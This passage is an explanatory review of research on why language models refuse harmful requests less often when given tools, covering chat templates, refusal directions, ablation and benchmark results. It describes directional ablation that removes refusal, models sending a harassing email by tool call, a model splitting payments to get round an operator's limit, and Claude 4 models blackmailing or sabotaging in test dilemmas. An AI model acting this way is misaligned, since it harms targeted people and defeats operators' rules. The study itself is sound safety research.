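# Tool schemas and structured actions as a distribution shift for refusal training

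## Refusal training in chat and what a tool-using model reads instead

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by computing a probability for each possible next piece. Developers train it further to act as an assistant, and part of that training teaches it to refuse harmful requests, usually in a sentence or two of polite prose. The first widely used assistants were chat programs that answered typed questions with text. Many assistants can now also use tools, which are functions, such as a calendar search or a bank transfer, that the model calls by writing a short structured instruction for other software to execute.

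Models refuse harmful requests less often when tools are present, and researchers give different explanations. One possible explanation is distribution shift, a difference between a model's inputs or outputs in training and those in use. On this account, models learn to refuse in conversations, and a prompt full of function definitions is too unlike a conversation for that behavior to carry over. Judging this explanation requires knowing what refusal training contains and how the text a tool-using model reads differs from it. It also requires a little geometry, because much of the evidence comes from measurements inside the network.

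### How training teaches refusal

An assistant begins as a base model, the product of pre-training on a huge body of text. A base model has no settled habit of answering or declining; it produces whatever is likely to come next. Supervised fine-tuning changes that. Developers assemble pairs of a prompt x and an exemplary answer y, and they adjust the network's weights to lower the loss

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

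where yₜ is the t-th piece of the answer. Lowering L makes the exemplary answer more probable after that prompt and, if the training generalises, makes similar answers more probable after prompts that resemble it. Chat refusal data are the pairs in which x is a harmful request in ordinary conversation and y is a refusal in prose.

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) splits refusals into a stock statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and a rationale that names the illegality or the danger, and finds that most answers in a public safety dataset contain both. Kim and Kim needed only 256 refusals, mixed with 1,024 ordinary instructions and answers, to teach base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to refuse. After this fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B complied with only 2 per cent of the prompts in each of two harmful test sets. But it also answered only 39 and 41 per cent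 of the prompts in two sets of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon. When Kim and Kim removed the stock statement from the training answers and kept the rationale, those figures rose to 71 and 60 per cent, while compliance with harmful prompts stayed at 2 per cent in one test set and rose from 2 to 6 per cent in the other. They explain this by saying that the model learns to associate the stock statement with the surface wording of the prompts it follows. The experiment is small, and commercial developers train on far more data, but it suggests that refusal learned from chat can depend partly on how a request is worded.

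Preference training usually comes next. It uses comparisons: two answers to the same prompt, with a mark from a person or another model showing which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score s, so that the probability of answer A beating answer B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A))).

Training then adjusts the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation achieves a similar result without a separate reward model. The comparisons favour refusals for harmful requests and helpful answers for harmless ones, so the assistant learns what to avoid as well as what to imitate.

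Neither method is mathematically limited to prose. A developer could put function definitions in x and make a harmful function call the losing answer, so whether refusal training covers tools depends on the data. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes safety training as overwhelmingly text-based, but that description comes from a reading of the published literature, not an audit of any developer's training set.

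### From messages to one sequence of tokens

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with an assigned number. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a chapter in the manual of a widely used software library, stresses that every such model, chat-trained or not, continues a sequence of tokens. Text from the user and text from the company that deploys the model arrive in the same sequence. The software around the model keeps a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant. A chat template, a short program that comes with the model, turns this list into a single string, with special markers to show where each message starts and whose it is. It ends the string with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

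Tools enter by the same route. The application's developer supplies a tool specification, the text that tells a model which functions it may call and with what arguments, usually as a tool schema, which is a specification in a structured format. Hugging Face's *Tool use* describes how the chat template receives the schema in JSON, a plain-text notation for named fields and their values, and copies it into the prompt. Hugging Face's *Tool Use, Unified* notes that the model never sees the code inside a function. It sees only the function's name, its description and the notes on its arguments.

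The finished string differs between model families. Google's *Appel de fonction avec Gemma 4*, the French edition of a guide to function calling, gives a complete example. It starts with the declaration of a temperature function, written in a compact notation that differs from standard JSON. The user's question about London comes next, and the model's turn is a call to the function with the city filled in. OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models on a fixed format called harmony, which covers the conversation, the model's reasoning and its function calls, and warns that the models will not work correctly with any other format.

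Roles also vary between model families. Most families put the operator system prompt, which is the set of instructions the deployer places before the user's message, under the system role. XTuner's *Chat Template Description* explains that in gpt-oss, the system message holds settings such as the reasoning effort and the knowledge cutoff, and a separate developer role holds the operator's material.

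### A harassing email, with and without tools

Suppose an employee who wants to torment a colleague types into a plain chat, "Write a message to my colleague Dana telling her that nobody in the office can stand her." Including the few markers the chat template adds, the model's entire input is a few dozen tokens long. Chat refusal data depict this kind of situation. A well-trained model says it can't help with a message meant to hurt someone, explains why, and perhaps offers to help him raise a grievance properly. If it complied, it would produce a draft that he would still have to send himself.

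The same employee now turns to his company's office assistant. The operator system prompt reads: "You are the office assistant of Marlow Ltd. Carry out employees' requests with the tools available. Do not ask for confirmation." Near it the template places the schema of an email tool:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "description": "Send an email from the employee's account.",
  "parameters": {
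    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to": {"type": "string", "description": "Recipient's address"},
      "subject": {"type": "string"},
      "body": {"type": "string", "description": "Text of the message"}
    },
    "required": ["to", "subject", "body"]
  }
}
```

His request hardly changes: "Write to dana@example.com that nobody in the office can stand her, and send it." A model that goes along with this need not write a sentence to him at all. It emits a tool call, a structured output that names a function and its arguments:

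```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "dana@example.com",
    "subject": "A word about you",
    "body": "Nobody in the office can stand you."
  }
}
```

The surrounding software parses the call, sends the email and places a tool output in the context:

```json
{"status": "sent", "recipient": "dana@example.com"}
```

The model then runs again on the longer sequence and reports in prose that the message was sent. Hugging Face stores the call in the history as an assistant message in its library manual's example about the temperature in Paris, so in later turns the model builds on the call as something it has already done.

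| Element | Plain chat | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Operator system prompt | none, or a short default | a role, an order to carry out requests, a ban on asking for confirmation |
| Tool schema | none | a function name, a description, three typed and required fields |
| Wording of the request | asks for a text | asks for a text and for an action |
| Form of compliance | prose | a tool call in a fixed format |
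| Form of refusal | prose, like any other reply | prose in place of the call; the schema has no field for declining |
| Tool output | none | a record that neither the user nor the model wrote |
| Next step | the model waits for the user | the model runs again without a new user message |
| Effect of compliance | a draft | a delivered email |

The example is short, whereas an assistant in real use may have dozens of schemas in its prompt. Tool outputs often arrive before the harmful step as well as after it. If the employee had given only Dana's name, the model would first have called a directory function, and the context would have included a staff record between his request and the model's decision to send.

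Researchers study such cases with matched requests, which present the same harmful or benign request in two or more settings. The two versions of the Dana request differ in every row of the table, so any of those differences could explain a fall in refusal from one to the other. Researchers can narrow down the cause with a tool exposure condition, in which the prompt lists tools but tells the model to answer in prose. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) used this condition alongside one with an agent-style system prompt and no tools, and another with tools and an explicit order to call them.

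### Activations, directions and projections

Refusal rates show that a model behaves differently with tools. To find out what has changed inside it, researchers examine its activations, the numbers the network computes on its way to the next token. At each token position, a long vector passes up through the model's layers, and each layer adds something to it. This vector is called the residual stream, and in Llama-3.1-8B it has 4,096 entries. Most studies of refusal read it at or near the last position before the reply begins, which Rodríguez and colleagues call the decision position. What the model has computed about the request by then can affect whether its first token starts an apology or a tool call.

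The simplest way to look for a concept in these vectors is to compare two averages. Let m₁ be the mean activation over one set of prompts (say, harmful requests) and m₀ the mean over another (benign ones), both at the same layer and position. The difference-in-means direction is

r = m₁ − m₀,  r̂ = r / ‖r‖,

where ‖r‖ is the length of r, so that r̂ has length 1. The projection of an activation h is the single number

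p(h) = h · r̂,

the sum of the products of matching entries. It measures how far h lies along the direction.

An imaginary model has two numbers per activation. Two harmful requests give (5, 5) and (3, 7), with mean (4, 6). Two benign requests give (2, 1) and (0, 3), with mean (1, 2). The difference between the means is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, √(9 + 16) = 5, gives r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The first harmful request's projection onto r̂ is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7.0. The second's is 7.4, and the benign requests' projections are 2.0 and 2.4.

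The separation of these four requests proves little because they were used to make the estimate. A fair test uses new requests, and the usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If two new harmful requests have projections of 7.0 and 3.0, and two new benign ones have 2.0 and 4.4, the harmful request scores higher in three of the four harmful-benign pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. If adding tools lowered all four projections by 2, the AUROC would still be 0.75 because it depends only on their order, even if the model had stopped refusing altogether. A high AUROC with tools present shows that harmful and benign requests remain distinguishable, but not whether the signal is strong enough to produce a refusal.

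### Changing an activation to test what it does

A projection that goes along with refusal may have no part in causing it. To test for a causal role, researchers alter the activations while the model runs and watch the output. Directional ablation removes everything that lies along r̂:

h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂.

In the toy model this takes (5, 5) to (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is zero. If the model now complies with requests that it used to refuse, the direction mattered. Steering adds or subtracts a multiple of the direction:

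h′ = h + α r̂.

Setting α = 5 moves the benign activation (2, 1) to (5, 5), the same point as one of the harmful requests, so we would expect the model to start refusing a harmless question. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a steered activation doesn't land exactly on a harmful one, and too large an α makes the model write nonsense. Researchers therefore have to check that the steered model still writes sensible text before they count its refusals.

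Activation patching takes its new value from another run of the same model. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, describe it as replacing activations at one component with those from a different input, in order to measure what that component contributes to the output. Gupta and colleagues use a narrow form that replaces only the projection:

h′ = h + (p_chat − p_tool) r̂.

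Suppose the Dana request has a projection of 7.0 in chat. With tools, its activation is (2, 4) and its projection is 4.4. Patching adds 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) to give (3.56, 6.08), which restores the projection to 7.0 without changing the rest of the tool run's activation. If the model then refused, the missing 2.6 would explain why it hadn't refused before the patch.

### The refusal direction and its later complications

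In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) combined these techniques to study refusal in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. They put harmful and harmless instructions into each model's chat template, computed the difference in mean activations at each layer and at several positions after the instruction, and kept the candidate direction that worked best on separate validation prompts. Ablating that one direction suppressed refusal of harmful instructions, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. They called it the "refusal direction" because of its effect, but noted that it might equally represent a concept such as harm or danger.

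Later work using the same method has found that more than one direction can mediate refusal. According to the literature review in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions that can each mediate refusal, and Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that a model's recognition of harm and its refusal do not always occur together. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, estimated a direction for each of 11 kinds of non-compliance, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. The cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Steering along any of the 11 nevertheless had much the same effect on how often the model refused, though the style of the refusal changed. Because steering along many directions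 can push a model towards refusing, success with one of them is weak evidence that the model uses that direction when it is not being steered.

Maskey and colleagues studied refusals in Llama-3.1-8B on tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. They found a single direction for refusals of harmful requests, and ablating it cut the refusal rate on those requests from 68 to 20 per cent. The direction for mistaken refusals of harmless requests varied with the task, and at one of the middle layers its average cosine similarity with the harmful-refusal direction was only 0.41.

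Gupta and colleagues reproduced the original result only in part. On plain chat prompts, ablation lowered refusal of harmful requests from 68 to 33 per cent in Command R 7B and by smaller amounts in Mistral 7B and Llama-3.1-70B. But it raised refusal from 78 to 94 per cent in Qwen3-14B, and refusal also rose in Gemma 3 27B. The choice of layer may explain the discrepancy. Gupta and colleagues used the layer with the largest gap between the two means, which was more than four fifths of the way through the model. At that layer, only Command R's direction passed the check required by Arditi and colleagues, that ablation barely changes the model's predictions on harmless prompts. The mixed result is evidence against assuming that a difference in means controls refusal in every model, but much weaker evidence against the original finding.

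### Two contrasts under one name

Papers use "the refusal direction" for two different contrasts. The harm contrast is the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean on benign ones, so it tracks a property of the request. The refusal contrast is the mean on harmful requests that the model refused minus the mean on harmful requests that it complied with, so it tracks a property of the model's response. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, subtracts the mean on non-refused prompts from the mean on refused ones and presents this as following Arditi and colleagues, who had contrasted harmful with harmless instructions.

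| Work | Mean over | Minus mean over | Name in the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | harmful instructions | harmless instructions | refusal direction |
| Gupta and colleagues | harmful requests | benign requests | refusal direction |
| Gupta and colleagues | refused harmful requests | harmful requests complied with | behavior-defined direction |
| Rodríguez and colleagues | harmful requests | benign requests | harm direction |
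| Rodríguez and colleagues | refused harmful requests | harmful requests complied with | refusal direction |
| *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* | refused prompts | non-refused prompts | refusal direction |
| Maskey and colleagues | refused harmful requests | answered benign requests | universal refusal direction |

In ordinary chat, the confusion does limited damage. If a model refuses nearly every harmful request and answers nearly every benign one, grouping prompts by harm gives nearly the same split as grouping them by refusal, so the harm contrast captures both. The refusal contrast is then hard to estimate, because it needs a fair number of harmful requests that the model complied with. Rodríguez and colleagues omit a direction in any setting with too few examples of either outcome.

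With tools, models comply with many more harmful requests, so grouping requests by harm and grouping them by refusal give different results, and it matters which contrast a study measures. A lower projection on the harm contrast could mean that the model represents the request as less harmful, whereas a lower projection on the refusal contrast could occur without that change. Gupta and colleagues computed both directions in five models and found cosines between 0.69 and 0.86, which they interpreted as a largely shared direction. But at 0.69 the directions are about 46 degrees apart, so tools could lower the projection on one without changing the projection on the other.

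## What it means for tool use to fall outside refusal training

Few users type a prompt that repeats a training example word for word, so almost everything a deployed model reads is new to it in some sense. Novelty alone therefore explains little, and the claim that tool use falls outside refusal training must be about both the data and the model.

Let x be the whole token sequence a model reads before it replies, and R(x) the probability that it refuses. A harmful request q has a chat version c(q), such as the employee's bare request for a message about Dana, and a tool version t(q), with the operator system prompt and the email schema around it. The refusal gap is

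G = mean over q of [R(c(q)) − R(t(q))].

The claim about the data is that refusal examples included many sequences like c(q) and few or none like t(q). That is a distribution shift in the strict sense, and anyone with access to the training set could check it by counting examples. The claim about the model is that this imbalance makes G positive. Counting cannot establish this, because a model might refuse just as reliably in settings its refusal data never covered, or might refuse less there for an unrelated reason.

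### Three changes that tools bring

People who say tool use falls outside refusal training usually mean that the input is unfamiliar. Schemas and tool outputs fill the prompt with text that doesn't appear in chat refusal data, and the harmful request may be a small part of the prompt.

Tool use also makes the model's output unfamiliar. Refusal training on chat makes refusing in prose more likely and complying in prose less likely, but a model with tools can also comply by starting a function call. Suppose a model scores each possible opening of its reply and picks one with probability proportional to e raised to its score. In chat, an apology scores 3 and a helpful sentence scores 0, so the model refuses 95 per cent of the time. Tools add a third opening, the start of a call, which scores 4. The refusal rate falls to 27 per cent, even though the other two scores have not changed. Training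 that compared only prose with prose would not have directly lowered the call's score.

The new form of output also makes refusal harder to define. As Rodríguez and colleagues point out, a model refusing with tools has to prevent an executable action as well as tell the user no, and it can do one without the other. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters a tool for fetching web pages. About a third of the calls the models made in response to harmful requests came with a written refusal. Those cases would count as refusals in a study that checks for apologies, but as compliance in one that checks for calls.

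Finally, the right response to a request may change when the model has tools. Suppose an employee types, "Move the reserve account to the new supplier today." In a chat window, the model can harmlessly draft an instruction to the bank. If it has a transfer function, it should ask who authorised the payment before acting. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) highlights such cases, in which a legitimate but underspecified request becomes risky once a model can act on it. Even a model that carried its chat behavior over perfectly would get this case wrong, because it would make the transfer without asking.

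Experiments with matched requests mostly leave out this last change because they use requests that a model should refuse in either setting. Gupta and colleagues go further and measure divergence only on requests that the model actually refused in chat. This cleanly measures whether refusal carries over, but it can't cover requests that are fine to discuss but wrong to carry out.

### The argument in four premises

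As an explanation of the refusal gap, distribution shift depends on four premises:

1. The refusal data were mostly chat.
2. Tool contexts differ from chat in features on which refusal depends.
3. Those features, and not the request, lower refusal.
4. Refusal examples in tool format would repair it.

The premise about the data is the easiest to test, at least for a developer, who could settle it by counting the refusal examples in each format.

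A difference between tool use and chat refusal data matters only if refusal depends on it. Curly brackets are rare in that data, but so are most town names, and nobody expects a model to stop refusing because a request mentions an unfamiliar town. To confirm the premise that tool use falls outside refusal training, a researcher would have to change one feature of the tool context, keep everything else fixed and see refusal change. If refusal stayed level through a series of such changes, the premise would fail. Two earlier findings give it some support. Kim and Kim's small experiment tied refusal partly to surface wording, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that safety training in English did not readily transfer to other languages and that Meta's developers collected safety data for each language separately. However, Wang and colleagues (2025), cited by Rodríguez and colleagues,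 found that refusal directions inside a model do carry over between languages. A model may therefore have the relevant internal signal in an unfamiliar setting and still refuse less.

The third premise is the hardest to isolate because a tool version usually adds unfamiliar text and makes the harmful action possible at the same time. This is true even of the tool exposure condition that Rodríguez and colleagues used. Its requests came from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for tool-using models, and a strength of the design is that it left their wording unchanged. But the prompt listed seven general-purpose tools together with the functions the harmful task required, so a fall in refusal could come from the presence of schemas or of those particular functions. Listing only irrelevant tools would help to separate these explanations, as would describing the same tool once in JSON and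 once in plain sentences. If refusal fell only when the tools could do the harm, or only when someone had reworded the request, unfamiliar format would be the wrong explanation.

Training a model to decline harmful tool calls should reduce those calls whatever caused them, so a reduction alone doesn't show that distribution shift was the cause. A comparison would support that explanation if refusals in tool format closed the gap between chat and tool use better than an equal number of additional chat refusals, on kinds of harm that neither set included, and without making the model refuse ordinary tool tasks. If the chat refusals worked equally well, the missing format would not have been the problem. Both kinds of training exist. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes AgentAlign, which combines refusals of harmful agent tasks with worked examples of benign ones, while Nawal and colleagues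 found that refusals in plain text alone reduced harmful calls in some models.

### What developers disclose about their safety data

Anthropic has made the clearest disclosure, about Claude 4, the family of models it released in 2025. In reinforcement learning, developers train a model in "environments" that supply prompts and score its replies. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that nearly all the environments meant to make Claude 4 harmless consisted of chat with a user and no tool calls, though they give no exact share. They conclude that this gap in coverage was largely responsible for the behavior they were investigating. Of all developers, they come closest to endorsing the distribution-shift explanation for their own model.

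However, the behavior was "agentic misalignment", which differs from compliance with a harmful request. In fictional dilemmas, models with tools sometimes blackmailed an engineer or sabotaged research without any user asking them to. A gap in training data that explains one failure may or may not explain the other.

Kutasov and colleagues then took chat environments built around harmful requests and added tool definitions and more varied system prompts, leaving the user's message unchanged. The tools were of no use for the task. Models trained on a mix that included the modified environments improved faster on the dilemmas than models trained on the plain chat versions, as we would expect from distribution shift. The size of the effect is less clear, since they describe it as substantial in their introduction and as small but significant where they report the experiment. Because they changed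 system prompts and tool definitions together, the result doesn't show what the tool definitions contributed.

Format coverage may still matter, but two other results from the same work show that it can't be all that matters. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant faced very similar dilemmas and behaved well reduced the misalignment rate only from 22 to 15 per cent, but the rate fell to about 3 per cent when the responses also explained the assistant's values. Training on three million tokens of pure chat, in which a user describes an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives reasoned advice, matched the improvement from roughly 85 million tokens of the tool-style dilemmas. *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account on Anthropic's main site, warns against assuming that standard chat-based training will generalise as well as it used to. Anthropic has also changed its safety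 training since Claude 4, so readers can infer little from the disclosure about the make-up of the data behind its current models.

Many of the controlled experiments use Llama 3.1 models, which Meta describes in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Meta built the safety data from adversarial prompts and from "borderline" prompts, which resemble harmful ones but deserve an answer. It used both in supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and wrote a guideline for the tone of refusals, which suggests that it had written replies in mind. The smaller models needed a higher proportion of safety data than the larger ones. Meta acknowledges that the variety of tools makes their risks hard to reduce fully, and focuses on web search. This shows some attention to tool safety, but the account of safety training doesn't include the share of refusals in tool format. It is therefore reasonable to infer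 that Llama 3.1's refusal data were mostly chat, but the report doesn't confirm it.

NVIDIA publishes unusual detail about its open Nemotron models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) lists 4,000 safety examples for supervised fine-tuning and 822,000 examples of tool use in conversation, a ratio of about 1 to 200. The safety prompts come from public collections with names like Harmful Tasks and Red-Team-2K. These names suggest ordinary text requests, but they don't establish the format of the examples. NVIDIA reused the safety examples from an earlier model. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it created that model's refusals by wrapping unsafe prompts in templates that elicit a suitable response, such as a helpline for a user at risk of self-harm. The safety examples in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also include brief reasoning about why the request may be unsafe. The same report separately describes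 its training data for search agents, which consists of conversations averaging 12 tool calls each.

By June 2026 NVIDIA was also training for safety in tool format. The method in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) places malicious instructions in tool outputs, and a program checks whether the model makes the tool call the attacker wanted. This teaches a model to ignore instructions planted in its data, but doesn't directly teach it to decline harmful requests from the user.

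None of these disclosures gives the number of refusals in the training data that had both a harmful user request and tool schemas in the prompt, which would settle the matter. Without that number, researchers have to infer the shift partly from the fall in refusal that the shift is supposed to explain. Rodríguez and colleagues tested eight open models and state that they cannot tell whether the gap comes from pre-training, instruction tuning, safety training, tool-use training or some interaction between them.

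### Other explanations for the same gap

The idea that safety training can miss some of what a model can do predates tool-using assistants. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls this mismatched generalisation, in which an input lies outside the safety data but within the much broader data that gave the model its abilities. The distribution-shift explanation applies this idea to tools. *Jailbroken* contrasts mismatched generalisation with competing objectives, in which a model's pre-training and its training to follow instructions conflict with its safety training. On this view, the schema would be incidental, and the office assistant fails because its operator told it to carry out requests without asking for confirmation and its training to follow instructions outweighed its safety training. A forceful enough order should then lower refusal in plain chat too, and a familiar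 tool format shouldn't prevent the conflict.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* trained agents first for safety and then for helpfulness, and found that 84 per cent of the safety gains survived, although it had hypothesised that they would largely disappear. This suggests that helpfulness training needn't erase safety. But the experiment concerned conflict between stages of training on legitimate requests, so it doesn't show how a model would respond to a conflict between an operator's order and a harmful request within one prompt.

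Tool-use training offers a different explanation. Developers train models on huge numbers of examples in which a schema appears and the right response to the user's request is a call. If few of those examples contain refusals, the model can lower its training loss by learning to make a call whenever it sees a schema. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, propose a similar explanation but don't trace the effect to a stage of training. They suggest that an available tool acts as an "affordance signal", a cue that an outcome is achievable, which lowers a model's threshold for breaking a rule it understands. They told Llama 3.1 70B that no transfer could exceed 1,000 dollars and that splitting a payment to get round the limit was forbidden. The model never gave advice that broke the policy when it could only reply in text,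 but with a transfer tool it broke the policy or tried to in 63 per cent of the plainest requests. When asked to move 2,000 dollars, for example, it declined in text, but with the tool it proposed two transfers of 1,000 dollars and made them.

That failure concerns an operator's rule, not a harmful request. It also fits distribution shift just as well, because giving the model a transfer tool both made the transfer possible and put new text in the prompt. A crude version of the tool-training account, in which a schema triggers a call regardless of the request, is easier to rule out. Nawal and colleagues gave seven models the same tool and the same page address with two different requests. When asked to summarise the page, the models called the tool 95 to 100 per cent of the time. When asked to use it for something harmful, they called it between 8 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on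 the model. The request affected whether the models called the tool, so tool training can at most have made a call more likely.

The remaining explanation is that harm is less explicit in an action than in a question. Suppose the employee asks his assistant to look up which parking space Dana uses and to set a reminder for five minutes before she leaves. Each call is ordinary office work, and a model would have to combine them to infer that he plans to wait by her car. On this account, the model refuses less because it has less to react to, not because the situation is unfamiliar. Nawal and colleagues provide indirect support. They divided 147 harmful requests into a topic, an operation (what the model should do with the topic) and a phrase setting the level of detail, and replaced or removed each part in turn. Neutralising the operation changed the rate of tool calls by 19 percentage points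 on average, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the detail, although the effect of the operation ranged from −6 to 40 points between models. If the operation matters that much, changing "write something cruel" to "send this" could lower refusal even without a schema. But every version in the experiment included a tool, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap between chat and tool use comes from wording.

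The explanations make different predictions about experiments that researchers could run:

| Explanation | Irrelevant tools added, same request | Stronger order to comply, no tools | Model tested before tool-use training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | refusal falls | little change | gap already present |
| Competing objectives | little change | refusal falls | gap present if the prompt orders action |
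| Tool-use training | refusal falls, most where the request fits a schema | little change | no gap |
| Less explicit harm | little change | little change | gap present where the request is reworded as an action |

The last column is the best way to tell distribution shift from the effects of tool-use training. The same training set can have refusal examples without tools and tool-use examples without refusals, and both gaps predict less refusal when schemas appear. Testing a checkpoint saved after the model has learned to refuse, but before it has seen any tool-use examples, would separate the two explanations. The checkpoint wouldn't need to be able to write a valid call, since the tool exposure condition asks only for an answer in prose. If adding schemas already lowered its refusal rate, tool-use training could not be the whole cause.

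## How far refusal falls when the same request comes with tools

Systematic measurements of refusal in tool-using models began in 2024. *AgentHarm* (2024) introduced a benchmark of 110 harmful tasks and 330 variations, covering 11 kinds of harm such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Many leading models carried out openly malicious tasks without a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to defeat safety training. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), Mistral Large 2 reached a harm score of 82.2 per cent when asked directly. The harm score measures how much of the task an agent completes.

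A high harm score doesn't show that tools lowered refusal, because the model might have complied in chat too. Kumar and colleagues compared chat with tool use in a study of browser agents, released in 2024 and published in 2025. The survey reports that GPT-4o complied with 12 per cent of harmful requests in chat and 74 per cent when asked directly as a browser agent. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) notes that the agent pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviors when people reworded the requests. The survey also describes a web agent by Chiang and colleagues that did not refuse 46.6 per cent of malicious tasks, although the same model refused all of them in chat.

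These gaps are large, but a browser agent differs from a chat assistant in almost everything it reads and writes, so finding out which differences matter requires changing only a few at a time.

### From plain chat to an order to act

Rodríguez and colleagues did this with the AgentHarm tasks. They tested eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, with extended reasoning switched off where possible. The wording of each task stayed the same, while the system prompt, the list of tools and a closing instruction changed:

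1. In plain chat, the system prompt calls the model a helpful assistant and the closing instruction asks for an answer in prose.
2. With the agent prompt alone, the system prompt describes an autonomous assistant in a live environment and tells it to call tools instead of describing steps. The prompt lists no tools.
3. In tool exposure with a milder prompt, the model sees seven general tools, such as email and bank transfers, and the functions the task needs. The system prompt no longer tells it to call them, and the closing instruction still asks for prose.
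4. Tool exposure with the agent prompt is the same, except that the system prompt again tells the model to call tools.
5. With an order to act, the model has the agent prompt and the task's functions, and the closing instruction tells it to carry out the request by calling them.

Every version of the agent prompt, including the milder one, also tells the model to use its own judgment about which requests to carry out. Rodríguez and colleagues used three wordings of each closing instruction and sampled eight replies to each. They compared the conditions only on tasks that don't hint at a particular tool. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model refused.

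| Model | Plain chat | Agent prompt, no tools | Tool exposure, milder prompt | Tool exposure, agent prompt | Order to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
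| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 82.6 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 85.0 | 78.0 |

All eight models refused less often when ordered to act than in plain chat. The drop ranged from 15.5 percentage points in Gemma-4-12B to 84.4 in Llama-3.1-8B, with a median of about 28. Refusal rates in chat were a poor guide to which models would still refuse when ordered to act. For example, Qwen3-32B refused slightly more often than Gemma-4-12B in chat but less than half as often when ordered to act.

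The agent prompt alone had no consistent effect on refusal. Its two largest effects were increases of about 8 points, in Ministral-3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. Listing the tools lowered refusal in every model, even though the closing instruction still asked for prose. None of the 95 per cent confidence intervals for these drops included zero. Listing the tools accounted for 35 to 88 per cent of the total fall in refusal with the agent prompt, depending on the model, and 23 to 62 per cent with the milder prompt.

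The gap between those two ranges shows that instructions affect refusal once tools are present. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal was 55.1 per cent with the milder prompt, 39.5 per cent when the system prompt favoured calling tools, and 9.6 per cent when the closing instruction demanded it. In Llama-3.1-70B, most of the fall came with tool exposure, and the order to act lowered refusal by only another 3.5 points. Listing tools therefore lowers refusal even without an order to use them, but how much further an order lowers it depends on the model.

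Rodríguez and colleagues also ran a smaller test with 250 scenarios about disclosing someone's private information. They kept the same system prompt throughout, which forbade such disclosures to unauthorised people, and compared a request for prose with an order to use a communication tool. Refusal fell from 99.6 to 0.4 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 86.4 per cent to zero in Qwen3-8B. It fell by only 8 and 11 percentage points in the two Gemma models, and the 4-point fall in gpt-oss-20b was not statistically significant. The effect therefore doesn't depend on AgentHarm or on a change of system prompt, but it is small in some models.

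### Refusals that come from having no tool

AgentHarm tasks ask for actions that a model can't perform in plain chat, such as posting to a blog or moving money, so some refusals in chat might have nothing to do with harm. For example, when asked to help launder money, Gemma-4-31B refused, saying that this was illegal and that it couldn't read email or transfer funds anyway. If missing tools increase refusals in chat, supplying them would lower the refusal rate even if harm affected the model's refusals as much as before.

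Rodríguez and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They sorted refusals by the reasons given and didn't count replies that mentioned only the lack of tools. But they counted refusals that gave no reason, which made up most of the Llama models' refusals in chat. They also tested benign AgentHarm requests, many of which the models refused. The next table applies the same counting rule to harmful and benign requests. All figures are percentages, and the second column leaves out refusals that didn't mention harm.

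| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Refused in chat with harm as a reason | Benign requests refused in chat | Harmful requests refused when ordered to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 29.0 | 31.7 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 53.6 | 41.8 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 95.8 | 38.6 | 53.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 17.7 | 25.2 | 60.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 94.5 | 33.3 | 67.3 |
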